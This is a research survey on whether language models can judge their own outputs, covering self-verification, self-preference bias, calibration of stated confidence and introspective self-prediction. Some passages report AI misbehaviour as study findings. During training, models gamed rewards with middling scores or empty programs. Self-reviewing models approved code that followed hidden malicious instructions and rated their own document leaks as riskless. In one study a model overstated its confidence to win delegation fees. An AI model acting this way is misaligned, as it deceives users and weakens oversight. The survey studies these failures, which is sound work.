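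A judge's verdict has to outweigh the evidence from the other attempts. In the development data for GSM8K, an answer that appeared three times out of four was right 77.8% of the time, and one that appeared once was right 9.7% of the time. The odds of being right were therefore more than 32 times higher for the majority answer, so a judge's acceptance should overturn a three-to-one majority only if the judge is more than 32 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. All the self-judges fell far short of this ratio. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) similarly reports that, in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, when the self-judge and the most common answer disagreed and only one was right, it was usually the common answer.

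Models judging their own solutions often looked at the right evidence but misread it. In one problem, a girl earns 4 dollars for each time she mows the lawn after the first four. The model quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that counted pay for every mowing, including the first four.

The larger judge also belonged to a different model family and had reasoning training, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered. Their result is strong evidence that a weak model should not be the final judge of its own solutions, but they didn't compare a self-judge with another model of equal ability.

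More capable models also have trouble choosing among their own solutions. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested two of them on 86 problems from AIME, an American school math competition with whole-number answers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem. At least one was right for 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a right one for only 41.9%. Its choices achieved 36% of the possible improvement over its accuracy without selection. The other model, Gemini-3.5-flash, achieved 43%.

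That shortfall is the gap between the self-judge and a perfect judge, which would already know every answer. The differences between the self-judge and real outside judges are much smaller. A stronger judge from another family raised accuracy by 3.5 points, or three of the 86 problems, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points, or two problems. These results are consistent with the idea that an outside judge helps when it is at least as capable as the solver, but the numbers are too small to establish this. Jain also reports that the shortfall was larger for the better solver, though two models are too few to show a trend.

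### Training a model to check itself

Training improves a model's ability to check its own solutions. If the model also gets better at judging other models' solutions, it has learned something general about mathematics or programming. If it improves only, or clearly more, on its own solutions, it may have learned to use information about itself.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models in two ways. One version of each model received rewards for solving mathematical problems and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions, with an answer key to determine who was right. Learning to solve did not bring a corresponding improvement in self-verification. Learning to judge, surprisingly, improved the models' solving about as much as direct training did. They then had the models judge solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with these accuracies:

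| Judge | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on their own solutions made all three models better at judging another model's solutions, so the models learned much that was general. For the largest model, learning to solve problems helped almost as much. The test may somewhat overstate how general the learning was, because the DeepSeek model derives from a Qwen model and may make similar mistakes. The test also doesn't rule out that the models improved more at judging their own solutions, which would require a matched comparison on both kinds.

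Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, found that models judge their own solutions better in pairs than one at a time. A model that scores each solution separately from 1 to 10 tends to give nearly all of them high marks. In one programming problem, a model gave full marks to 12 of its 16 solutions, although only four were correct. Comparing two solutions makes their differences easier to see. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, comparing pairs raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b's chosen solutions from 66.1% to 73.3%. The model's weights and its 16 solutions were the same in both conditions, so a poor result in self-verification may partly reflect the method of asking. An outside judge could compare the same pairs, but the experiments didn't include one.

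Singh, Li and colleagues also trained a model to solve programming problems and, in the same training, to compare its solutions. At first the model found ways to earn rewards without learning either skill. It could give every solution a middling score, which was never badly wrong, or submit empty programs, which were easy to reject correctly. The researchers prevented this by rewarding only scores close to the truth and by including at least one correct solution in every pair.

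Training on the model's current solutions worked better than training on solutions it wrote before training began. The judge may have been learning the mistakes its current version makes, but an outside judge could learn those from the same marked solutions.

An answer key can show that a solution is wrong, but not which step is faulty. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, address this by giving a model a correct reference solution along with its own attempt. The model can then often find the flaw by comparing the two. They train a second copy of the model to produce the same feedback from the attempt alone, so the judge doesn't need references after training.

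In one test, Qwen3-8B revised its solutions in response to a judge's feedback for up to 20 rounds. On the hardest science questions, it scored 1.5% without a judge, 2.1% with its own untrained feedback, and 21% with feedback from the trained judge. The new information came from the reference solutions, so the improvement doesn't mean that the model could already recognise these errors.

Wu and Raghunathan also trained smaller models to judge the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematical solutions. The solver reached 26.4% with a trained judge half its size, compared with 27.4% when the trained judge was as large as the solver and had started from the same weights. Sharing the solver's weights therefore added at most one percentage point, and the larger judge's greater ability could account for that. The smaller judge belonged to the same model family as the solver, so the two may still have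 shared habits that an unrelated judge would lack. Comparing two equally capable models from different families, as Xiao and colleagues did with exam answers, could settle how much of the skill is specific to a model judging its own output.

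## How authorship changes a model's judgement

Models that grade text often rate their own answers more generously than an independent judge would. A model might do this because it has information about its answer that other readers don't, or because it is biased. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above text by other models or people, even when human readers consider the two equally good. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from other text.

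Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models prefer a text because they wrote it. With simple prompts, all three models they tested could distinguish their own outputs from other text more than half the time. Fine-tuning made recognition nearly perfect. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own text, self-preference rose and fell roughly linearly with recognition. They also trained models on other properties of text to check whether something besides recognition could explain the link. The correlation doesn't show what the models recognised in their text, or whether recognising it made their ratings more accurate.

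### What the model might be responding to

A model may favour its own text because it finds that text probable. Perplexity measures how improbable a text of $n$ tokens is to a model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model. It is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. Models mostly choose tokens they consider likely, so their own text tends to have low perplexity for them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Koki Wataoka and colleagues (2024) traced self-preference to this familiarity after finding that models gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity. An outside judge can't calculate the writing model's perplexity without its weights, so this cue is nearly private. But a judge that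 favors low perplexity will also favor it in text it didn't write, and low perplexity doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can give a common falsehood a higher probability than the truth.

Shared errors could produce the same favouritism, because a model that has learned a falsehood will tend to approve it in its own answers. An outside judge that has learned the same falsehood will approve it too.

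The model might also recognise its own style, but any reader can learn a writer's style from samples. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that even a choice of content can identify the writer. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same 200 prewritten sentences. A simple classifier compared each selection with the five most similar ones and identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

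### How well models recognise their own text

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement among studies of self-recognition to how researchers ask the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models generally recognized their own text better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone. Models also did better when the texts were in the user's message than when they appeared as the model's own earlier replies.

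Much of this apparent recognition was a guess based on quality, because models tended to claim the better text. St. Amand and colleagues measured the models' general ability by their Elo scores, which are based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. When a model compared two texts in the user's message, its accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for every 100 Elo points it had over the other writer. Accuracy fell below chance when the other writer was stronger. If a model infers that it wrote a text because the text is good, it can't then treat authorship as evidence of quality without counting the same impression twice.

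Quality doesn't explain everything, because in the same format the fitted results put 21 of 23 model configurations above chance against writers with equal Elo scores. But St. Amand and colleagues didn't control for the length or correctness of the texts, and they cite earlier work in which Llama 3 8B recognised its own text less well once the lengths were equal.

They also trained three models to recognise text, then had them rank answers to 805 instructions. After learning to pick out its own text, GPT-OSS 20B ranked that text an average of 0.76 places higher. When they trained it to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B instead, it ranked Qwen's text 1.14 places higher. Its preference followed the text it had been trained to claim, even when the claim was false. A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned to choose that text whatever the question, because the training taught it to choose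 one writer's text from a pair. Consistent with this, the effect was largest when the training format was closest to the ranking task. The results also varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own text lower after five of seven kinds of training.

### Wrong answers by other models

A model acting as judge can seem to favour its own answers simply because the question is too hard for it. If it wrongly answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will pick its own "Sydney" over another model's "Canberra", but it would also pick "Sydney" if another model had written it.

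Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by looking only at questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's. An answer key determined which answer was worse, or other models did so for open-ended tasks. The researchers first measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer over the rival's. They then replaced the judge's answer with one by another model that was also worse than the rival's, and measured the vote again. The self-preference that remains is

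$$\Delta = s_J(a_J, r) - s_J(a_K, r),$$

where $s_J(a, r)$ is the probability that judge $J$ prefers answer $a$ to the rival's answer $r$, $a_J$ is the judge's own answer, and $a_K$ is the other model's.

On MMLU, for example, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0% and for other models' wrong answers with about 42.7%, which leaves 19.3 points of self-preference. The same comparison reduced Llama-3.1-8B's apparent self-preference from 35.5% to 0.3 points.

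Across 37,448 comparisons, this correction removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance. Roytburg and colleagues regard the removed part as measurement error. (Their abstract applies the 89.6% to the self-preference that stays significant, but the main text and the results for individual models fit the reading given here.) The correction doesn't make the judges more accurate, because their votes for wrong answers are still wrong.

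The remaining 10.4% was unevenly spread. On MMLU, it grew with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-weight model to 19.3 for the 72-billion-weight model. These models might have favored a particular wrong option when the other model had chosen a different one. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only cases where both models had chosen the same wrong option, and report consistent results with more statistical uncertainty. They suggest that the cause may be a preference for certain styles of persuasion, acquired in training.

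Useful private information should have the opposite effect, because a model that could detect when it had guessed should reject its own mistakes more readily than another author's. GPT-4 did something like this with news summaries, where it was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. But a judge that rated all its own work too low would do the same, so researchers would have to check whether GPT-4 rejected its good summaries just as readily.

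### The same text under different labels

Researchers can separate authorship from quality by keeping the text fixed and changing only who appears to have written it. *Self-Correction Bench* plants the same error in either the model's reply or the user's message. Models were much worse at correcting the error when it appeared in their own reply, though they hadn't written it in either case.

Tsui traced part of this difference to the hidden states of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui averaged the difference between the states in the two conditions to get a single vector. When Tsui subtracted this vector while a model processed an error in its own reply, the model corrected more errors, including in datasets not used to calculate the vector. The vector might represent the text's position in the conversation rather than its author, because the two always changed together.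 Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, was slightly better at correcting errors in its own replies on two of three datasets.

Khullar and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reliably help models that review their own work as agents. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote code patches and rated their correctness, and the researchers compared the ratings with software test results. When the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, GPT-5's ratings separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the patch in a follow-up to its own reply, and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply. It fell mainly because GPT-5 gave faulty patches higher ratings. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them itself, its AUC was 0.99 in both the follow-up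 and same-reply formats.

GPT-5 did worse at finding errors when it judged patches in its own conversation than in a new one. If the hidden states from its own reply had helped, it should have done better. This is an imperfect test of the original states, because the researchers reinserted saved patches without the reasoning behind them. The score of 0.99 in a new conversation also left almost no room for improvement. But any benefit from the states was too small to offset the bias.

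In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. In a simulation where models leaked confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

The bias was usually strongest when the model had written the text itself, and in the coding tests it often disappeared when another model had written the code. Models therefore seem to respond to something in their own text as well as to its place in the conversation. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written a patch made little difference, and average ratings under different labels typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10.

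Chae and colleagues found a clearer effect of such labels when they had the ten models rate the sets of story elements from 1 to 7. They labelled each set as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, and half of the labels were false. Sets labelled as the judge's own received an average of about 4.9, and sets labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of which model had chosen them. All ten judges gave higher ratings to sets labelled as their own. In proportion to the scale, the shift is only slightly larger than the half point that Khullar and colleagues treat as small, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

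Chae and colleagues paired sets that the judge rated similarly without labels, which partly explains why the true author had no influence in this experiment. The more informative result is that false labels had as much effect as true ones. A judge that recognised its own selections would have had a reason to discount the false labels, but the judges didn't discount them. In a separate test without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

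### Whether a model knows which model it is

Some experiments have used the names of real models as labels, so a judge's scores may also reflect the reputations of those names. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model was judging. Claude seemed to favour itself and Gemini to disparage itself, but reputation may explain both results.

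A model may also not recognize its own name. In examples from *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale identified itself as ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5 identified itself as Claude. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its identity in Chinese, it said it was ChatGPT, then said DeepSeek had developed it. The post suggests that models may pick up such identities from text about earlier assistants or from training on another model's outputs.

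Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models "Which AI model do you think you are?" without the system prompt that would normally identify them. They could identify their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their size or version. They also judged their own abilities poorly. Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The models barely changed their estimates even when they could search the web and test themselves by writing code. Most of the changes came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they were released later.

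Variengien presents these as quick experimental results, and they are too preliminary to show how general the problem is. They fit Variengien's suggestion that models learn what they are like more from text about earlier models than from their own behaviour. Anyone can read that text, and an outside judge can also look up a model's published test scores.

### Whether recognising the author helps

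The writer's identity can help a judge that also has information about the writer's reliability. If one model is right 80% of the time and another 50%, a judge that can't assess an answer directly should rate the first model's answers as more likely to be correct. Xiao and colleagues' general predictor improved slightly in this way when it was given the writer's name. An outside judge can get this information from a label and a record of past results. A self-judge that recognises its own text still needs the record, and Variengien's tests suggest that even frontier models estimate their own abilities poorly.

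Even if a model recognised its own output perfectly and had an accurate record of how often it is right, that information would justify only the same confidence in every answer. If it is right 80% of the time, that confidence would be 80%, even for the wrong answers. To find those, it has to examine the answers themselves or use some other sign of uncertainty. None of these experiments shows that recognising its own text helps a model find its errors, and GPT-5 found more of its faulty patches when nothing in the conversation suggested that it had written them.

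## Repeated answers and stated confidence

A model can show uncertainty by changing its answer when a user repeats a question. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4 will often switch between answers, while a model that has learned the capital thoroughly will keep repeating it. Researchers call the degree of agreement among repeated answers "self-consistency".

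### Counting repeated answers

To measure self-consistency, a user asks the model the same question several times in separate conversations, at a temperature above zero so that the answers can differ. The user then groups answers that mean the same thing. "Sydney", "It's Sydney" and "The capital is Sydney" go into one group, and "Canberra" goes into another. The largest group gives the final answer, and its share of the total can serve as a confidence score. If seven of ten answers name Sydney, the score is 0.7.

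That score ignores how the other three answers divide. Semantic entropy takes every group into account. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, credit the method to Farquhar and colleagues (2024), who clustered sampled answers by meaning and calculated the entropy over the clusters. In its simplest version, where $p(C_k)$ is the share of answers in group $k$,

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_k p(C_k)\,\ln p(C_k).$$

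The entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing. Seven answers for Sydney and three for Canberra give 0.61. If those three instead name Canberra, Melbourne and Perth, the entropy rises to 0.94. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded sentences that all name Sydney would count as ten different answers, with an entropy of 2.30.

Taking the most common answer can also make a model more accurate. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of five samples is independently right with probability $p$. The majority is right when at least three samples are, which has probability

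$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

For $p = 0.6$, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right 68% of the time. For $p = 0.4$, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, so the majority is right 32% of the time. More samples widen the gap. With 101 samples, the majority is right about 98% of the time for $p = 0.6$ and about 2% for $p = 0.4$.

The samples look the same in both cases, with about 60% of the answers in one group and 40% in the other. Agreement shows what the model tends to say, and is evidence of truth only on subjects where that tendency is usually right. A developer can identify those subjects by testing the model on questions with known answers, but a user who asks about something new has to assume that agreement is evidence of truth there too.

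### Who can count the answers

A single transcript doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer again. Someone who can query the model can find out by repeating the question and counting the answers. With access to the model's output probabilities, they may not need to repeat it, because one run on a multiple-choice question gives the probability of every option. This advantage comes from having the samples or probabilities, which a person or a different model can also have. A model judging itself in an ordinary conversation has only the one answer it wrote, and it can't access the probabilities behind that answer when it generates later tokens.

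*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out that companies often withhold the token probabilities of their frontier models and that drawing many samples quickly becomes expensive. A model that could describe the spread of its own answers in one reply would save users that cost. Such a report might also meet the strict definition of introspection that Song, Lederman and colleagues proposed, since an outsider who needed twenty samples to match it would be using more computation than the model. The definition would be harder to meet on multiple-choice questions, where an outsider with the probabilities needs only one run.

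### Describing the spread in one reply

Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether models can give such a description. They sampled 50 answers to each question, then took another answer and hid one of its words. A judge model guessed the hidden word twice, once after reading the 50 answers and once after reading only the tested model's summary of what it might answer. If the summary captured the spread of answers, the two sets of guesses should match. The score is the average distance between them, so lower is better.

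For Qwen2.5-72B, a plain answer with no mention of alternatives scored 91 thousandths, where lower is better. Asking the model to summarise all its possible answers gave 94, and having it reason about them first gave 96. Giving the model 20 of its own sampled answers before it wrote the summary improved the score to 84. Across 16 models, neither summary method consistently beat the plain answer without samples, and four models with reasoning training did no better.

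The plain answer was hard to beat because Qwen2.5-72B gave the same answer every time on half of the questions, and a single answer is the ideal summary for those. But the model often failed to identify them. On 36% of all questions, its reasoned summary offered several answers although its samples agreed on one. It may have been listing answers that somebody could reasonably give, which requires knowledge of the subject rather than self-knowledge. By another model's assessment, the reasoned summaries still contained the true answer more often than plain answers did, 74.1% of the time compared with 71.3%.

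Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that models do have privileged access in *Me, Myself, and π*. They had models reason through each ethical dilemma ten times and recorded how often they chose each option. They then asked the models to predict, without reasoning first, what they would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Across all the paper's tasks, models also tended to predict themselves better than other models predicted them, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

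But the predicted spread also came from ten runs, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can describe its spread in one reply. KL divergence, the measure of closeness, also heavily penalises a forecast that gives almost no chance to an option the model sometimes chooses. Predictions could therefore score better than the immediate answers just by spreading probability more evenly across the options, without any self-knowledge. Inside Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the text. They conjecture that this produces a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model may have predicted its choice by reasoning more carefully about the ethics.

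### Judgements about language and the probabilities behind them

Comparisons between models also have to allow for each model's similarity to itself, as Song, Hu and Mahowald did in their study of linguistic knowledge. They tested 21 open models, with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights, on pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The probability a model gives to a whole sentence measures how likely it is to write it, so they took the model's underlying preference to be

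$$\Delta\mathrm{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

They also asked each model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities it assigned to the replies "1" and "2". They averaged over both orders of the sentences to cancel any bias towards the one listed first. This gave a second measure, the model's stated preference, $\Delta\mathrm{Meta}$. If models can access their own probabilities, model A's stated preferences should match A's sentence probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model B.

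All the models did better than chance on both measures. But on the pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation between stated and underlying preferences was never above 0.25, even when both came from the same model. After controlling for how similar any two models' sentence probabilities were, a model's stated judgements predicted its own probabilities slightly less well than expected from the general trend.

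In a second experiment, Song, Hu and Mahowald asked models which of two words better continued a text. They used 1,000 items from each of four sources: Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Items from the last two sources have no right answer, so two models couldn't agree on them merely because both knew the answer. That made any self-knowledge easier to detect, but the researchers again found no advantage for a model judging itself.

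These questions were about English, though, not about the model. A model can answer them well by considering grammar, just as Evans's speaker considers armies and governments when asked about a world war. In the grammar experiment, models with at least 70 billion weights were more accurate when they answered the question than when the researchers compared their sentence probabilities, so they may have done better by ignoring those probabilities. The study is good evidence that a model's ordinary judgements don't draw on its own probabilities in a way that sets it apart from similar models, but weaker evidence about what a model could report if someone asked about the probabilities themselves or trained it to answer.

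### The delegate game

Asking a model how sure it is has a different weakness, which is that models are trained on many confident and hesitant remarks by people and can imitate either without drawing on any internal signal. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this by adapting tests that psychologists use on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a trial when they are unsure.

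In Ackerman's delegate game, a model answers each of a series of hard questions or hands it to a teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. Before the game, the model sees which of 50 earlier questions the teammate got right. If the teammate got 60% right, the model should answer when its own chance of being right is above 60% and delegate otherwise. It never has to state its confidence. A separate test beforehand records which questions the model gets right and, for some models, the probability it gives each option.

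A model that can't tell its easy questions from its hard ones can score no higher than it would by always answering or always delegating, whichever is better. Only one of the tested models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beat that score on any set of questions. It did so by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. The models dated from early 2024 to August 2025.

Team scores understate what a model can detect, because a model may have a useful signal but set the wrong threshold for acting on it. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the project, describes GPT-4o as answering too often and Claude 3 Haiku as delegating too often. Ackerman therefore relied mainly on partial correlations, which measure how strongly two things are linked after removing what other variables explain. The partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer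 was at most 0.3. The link between the entropy of the model's earlier option probabilities and its decision was stronger, reaching nearly 0.5 for the best model. The second comparison is fairer to the models, because their option probabilities only moderately predicted correctness, with AUCs between 0.5 and 0.75.

### Simpler explanations for good delegation

A model could delegate sensibly by judging how hard a question looks. Ackerman's correlations control for topic, answer type, question length and the share of the question's characters that aren't letters. For the science questions, they also control for human difficulty ratings, and for some models they include the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

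The models did use such cues, often badly. Nearly 30% of the surface features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on these. Together, the cues often influenced decisions at least as much as the model's own uncertainty did.

The game did reduce this problem. When Ackerman had models rate their confidence directly, the ratings in most cases followed surface cues more closely than the delegation decisions did, and followed the model's own entropy less closely. Explanations were even less reliable. When Claude Opus 4.1 was free to comment on its choices, it gave its earlier score as 22% in one reply and 64% in another, although it had seen only its teammate's marks.

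The link with entropy could also have a mechanical explanation. The model must output either an answer or a letter that stands for its teammate, and these options compete for probability. When one answer has a high probability, less is left for the teammate's letter, so the model will tend to answer when it is sure, even if it isn't monitoring its own confidence. Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer, and saw the question again if it had chosen to. The link with entropy was weaker in this version but generally remained in the models tested.

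The controls do not include a comparison with another model. Models of similar ability tend to fail on the same questions, so one model's uncertainty might predict another model's delegation almost as well as that second model's own uncertainty does. Ackerman could have tested this as Song, Hu and Mahowald did, by correlating each model's decisions with every other model's entropy and accounting for similarity between models. The controls' short list of surface features also leaves out much that a capable reader could notice. In other tests of introspection, Singh and colleagues found that a simple probe on the vectors of the input words matched the model's own performance. The delegate game therefore shows that some models act on information related to their own uncertainty, but not how much of that information an outside judge could have worked out from the question.

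### Training a model to report its uncertainty

Later work with the game suggests that reports and decisions draw on a common signal. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* compared Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence with the uncertainty in its option probabilities when it answered the same question separately. The two were related before any special training. Training the model only on choices to answer or delegate, with no confidence ratings in the examples, then improved its stated confidence. Altering particular directions in the hidden states also changed the confidence reports while largely preserving the accuracy of the answers. Because this causally links the reports to an internal state, they are more than an imitation of confident or hesitant speech.

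Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, asked what a model learns when it trains to predict its own accuracy. They gave ten small open models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They calculated self-consistency from the probabilities of the $M$ options as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of those probabilities. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it always picks the same option. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others has a self-consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

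Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). Yax and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of each model together with a probe that estimated accuracy from the model's hidden states before the model answered. On topics outside the training questions, the average correlation with accuracy rose to 0.73.

On medical questions, however, the estimates mostly followed self-consistency. Qwen3.5-9B's estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with self-consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and they were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. The estimates followed accuracy closely only in arithmetic, where the test questions resembled the training questions. There, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with self-consistency. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science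 or medicine, the estimates again followed self-consistency.

A model's hidden states can therefore reveal its spread of answers before it has sampled any. A probe halfway through the network could also track self-consistency, so the information doesn't come only from the final layer. Yax and colleagues liken this to first-person knowledge. They compare the learned accuracy on familiar topics to what an outside observer could learn from a record of the model's results.

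The comparison with an observer seems right, since anyone with the marked answers can learn where a model does well. The first-person label is less well supported, because the experiments didn't test how well a different model could learn to predict the same spread of answers from the questions. Even a perfect estimate of self-consistency has the same limitation as a majority vote, because a model also answers consistently when it has firmly learned something false.

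### Stated confidence in current models

Most users see only the confidence a model states. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 private questions, using the Brier score. For each answer, this is $(c - y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.25 at 50%.

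The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence accordingly. Even a fairly capable model can do worse than this baseline if it is overconfident. On four-option questions, a guesser that always reports 25% confidence has an average Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better), while a model that is right 60% of the time but always reports 95% averages 0.36. Two of the models did better than the human tester. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones.

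Stated confidence can also differ from a model's token probabilities. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the two on an exam in English and several African languages. In English, both were about equally well calibrated. In the African languages, the calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, and six of the seven models had a larger error for stated confidence. If stated confidence simply reported the token probabilities, it should match them about as well in any language the model can answer in. The gap was small on a second task, so its size depends on the questions as well as the language.

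Training may make a model's stated confidence diverge from the consistency of its repeated answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* cites earlier findings that base models are usually well calibrated, and that training them to follow instructions can worsen their calibration because the reward models used in that training tend to give confident answers higher scores.

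A model might not report its uncertainty accurately even if it had perfect access to it. *The Confidence Game* (2026) told a model its true probability of success on each task, then let it choose what confidence to signal to a user deciding whether to delegate the task. The model earned a fee if the user delegated, but overclaiming could harm its reputation later. It signalled high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true chance of success was low. It also misrepresented its confidence on real tasks, which made its signals less informative. A user who suspects this can ask the question several more times and count how often each answer appears.

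## Predicting its own behaviour and explaining its own computation

Privileged access should be easiest to find when a question is about the model itself, such as what it would say. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment around such questions in *Looking Inward*, and a lot of later research builds on it.

In one prompt, Binder and colleagues asked a model to suppose that it had to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with another country, and to give the second character of what it would have written. If it would have written "Togo", the right reply is "o". In other prompts, they asked whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked for a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and just answer. The model had to reply without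 writing out any reasoning. They checked its prediction by asking it the original question in a separate conversation.

### Predicting itself and predicting another model

Before training, the models' predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common response. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on six datasets it had not trained on. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o and from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 3.1 70B. Any model might have learned as much from the same examples, so the researchers also trained each model to predict the other.

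| Predictor | Predicting Llama | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o is the more capable model, yet it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. The average advantage of self-prediction, $s$, was 14.8 percentage points, but GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than other models did. When Xiao and colleagues had two large models predict from the question alone which answers would be right, $s$ was about zero when measured by accuracy.

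The trained models also became better at estimating how likely their possible responses were, although their training examples recorded only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect self-predictor would give "a" a 70% chance of being the second character. On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour cut the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training across models cut it only to 21.3. Llama's improvement was smaller for other properties.

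A model might still predict itself well by memorising facts about itself. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about what the model would say, but it changed the model's responses to other prompts. Where the response had changed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model relying on memorised facts should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

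### Running the answer internally

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract the "u" in later ones. This would explain why the predictions followed the changed behaviour, because the simulation would use the model's current weights.

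Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They did no better than always guessing the most common response when predicting the length of their answers, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review. One pass through the network may be enough to work out a word, but it is unlikely to be enough for a whole story. The evidence for self-simulation is indirect, since Binder and colleagues did not look for the two steps inside a model.

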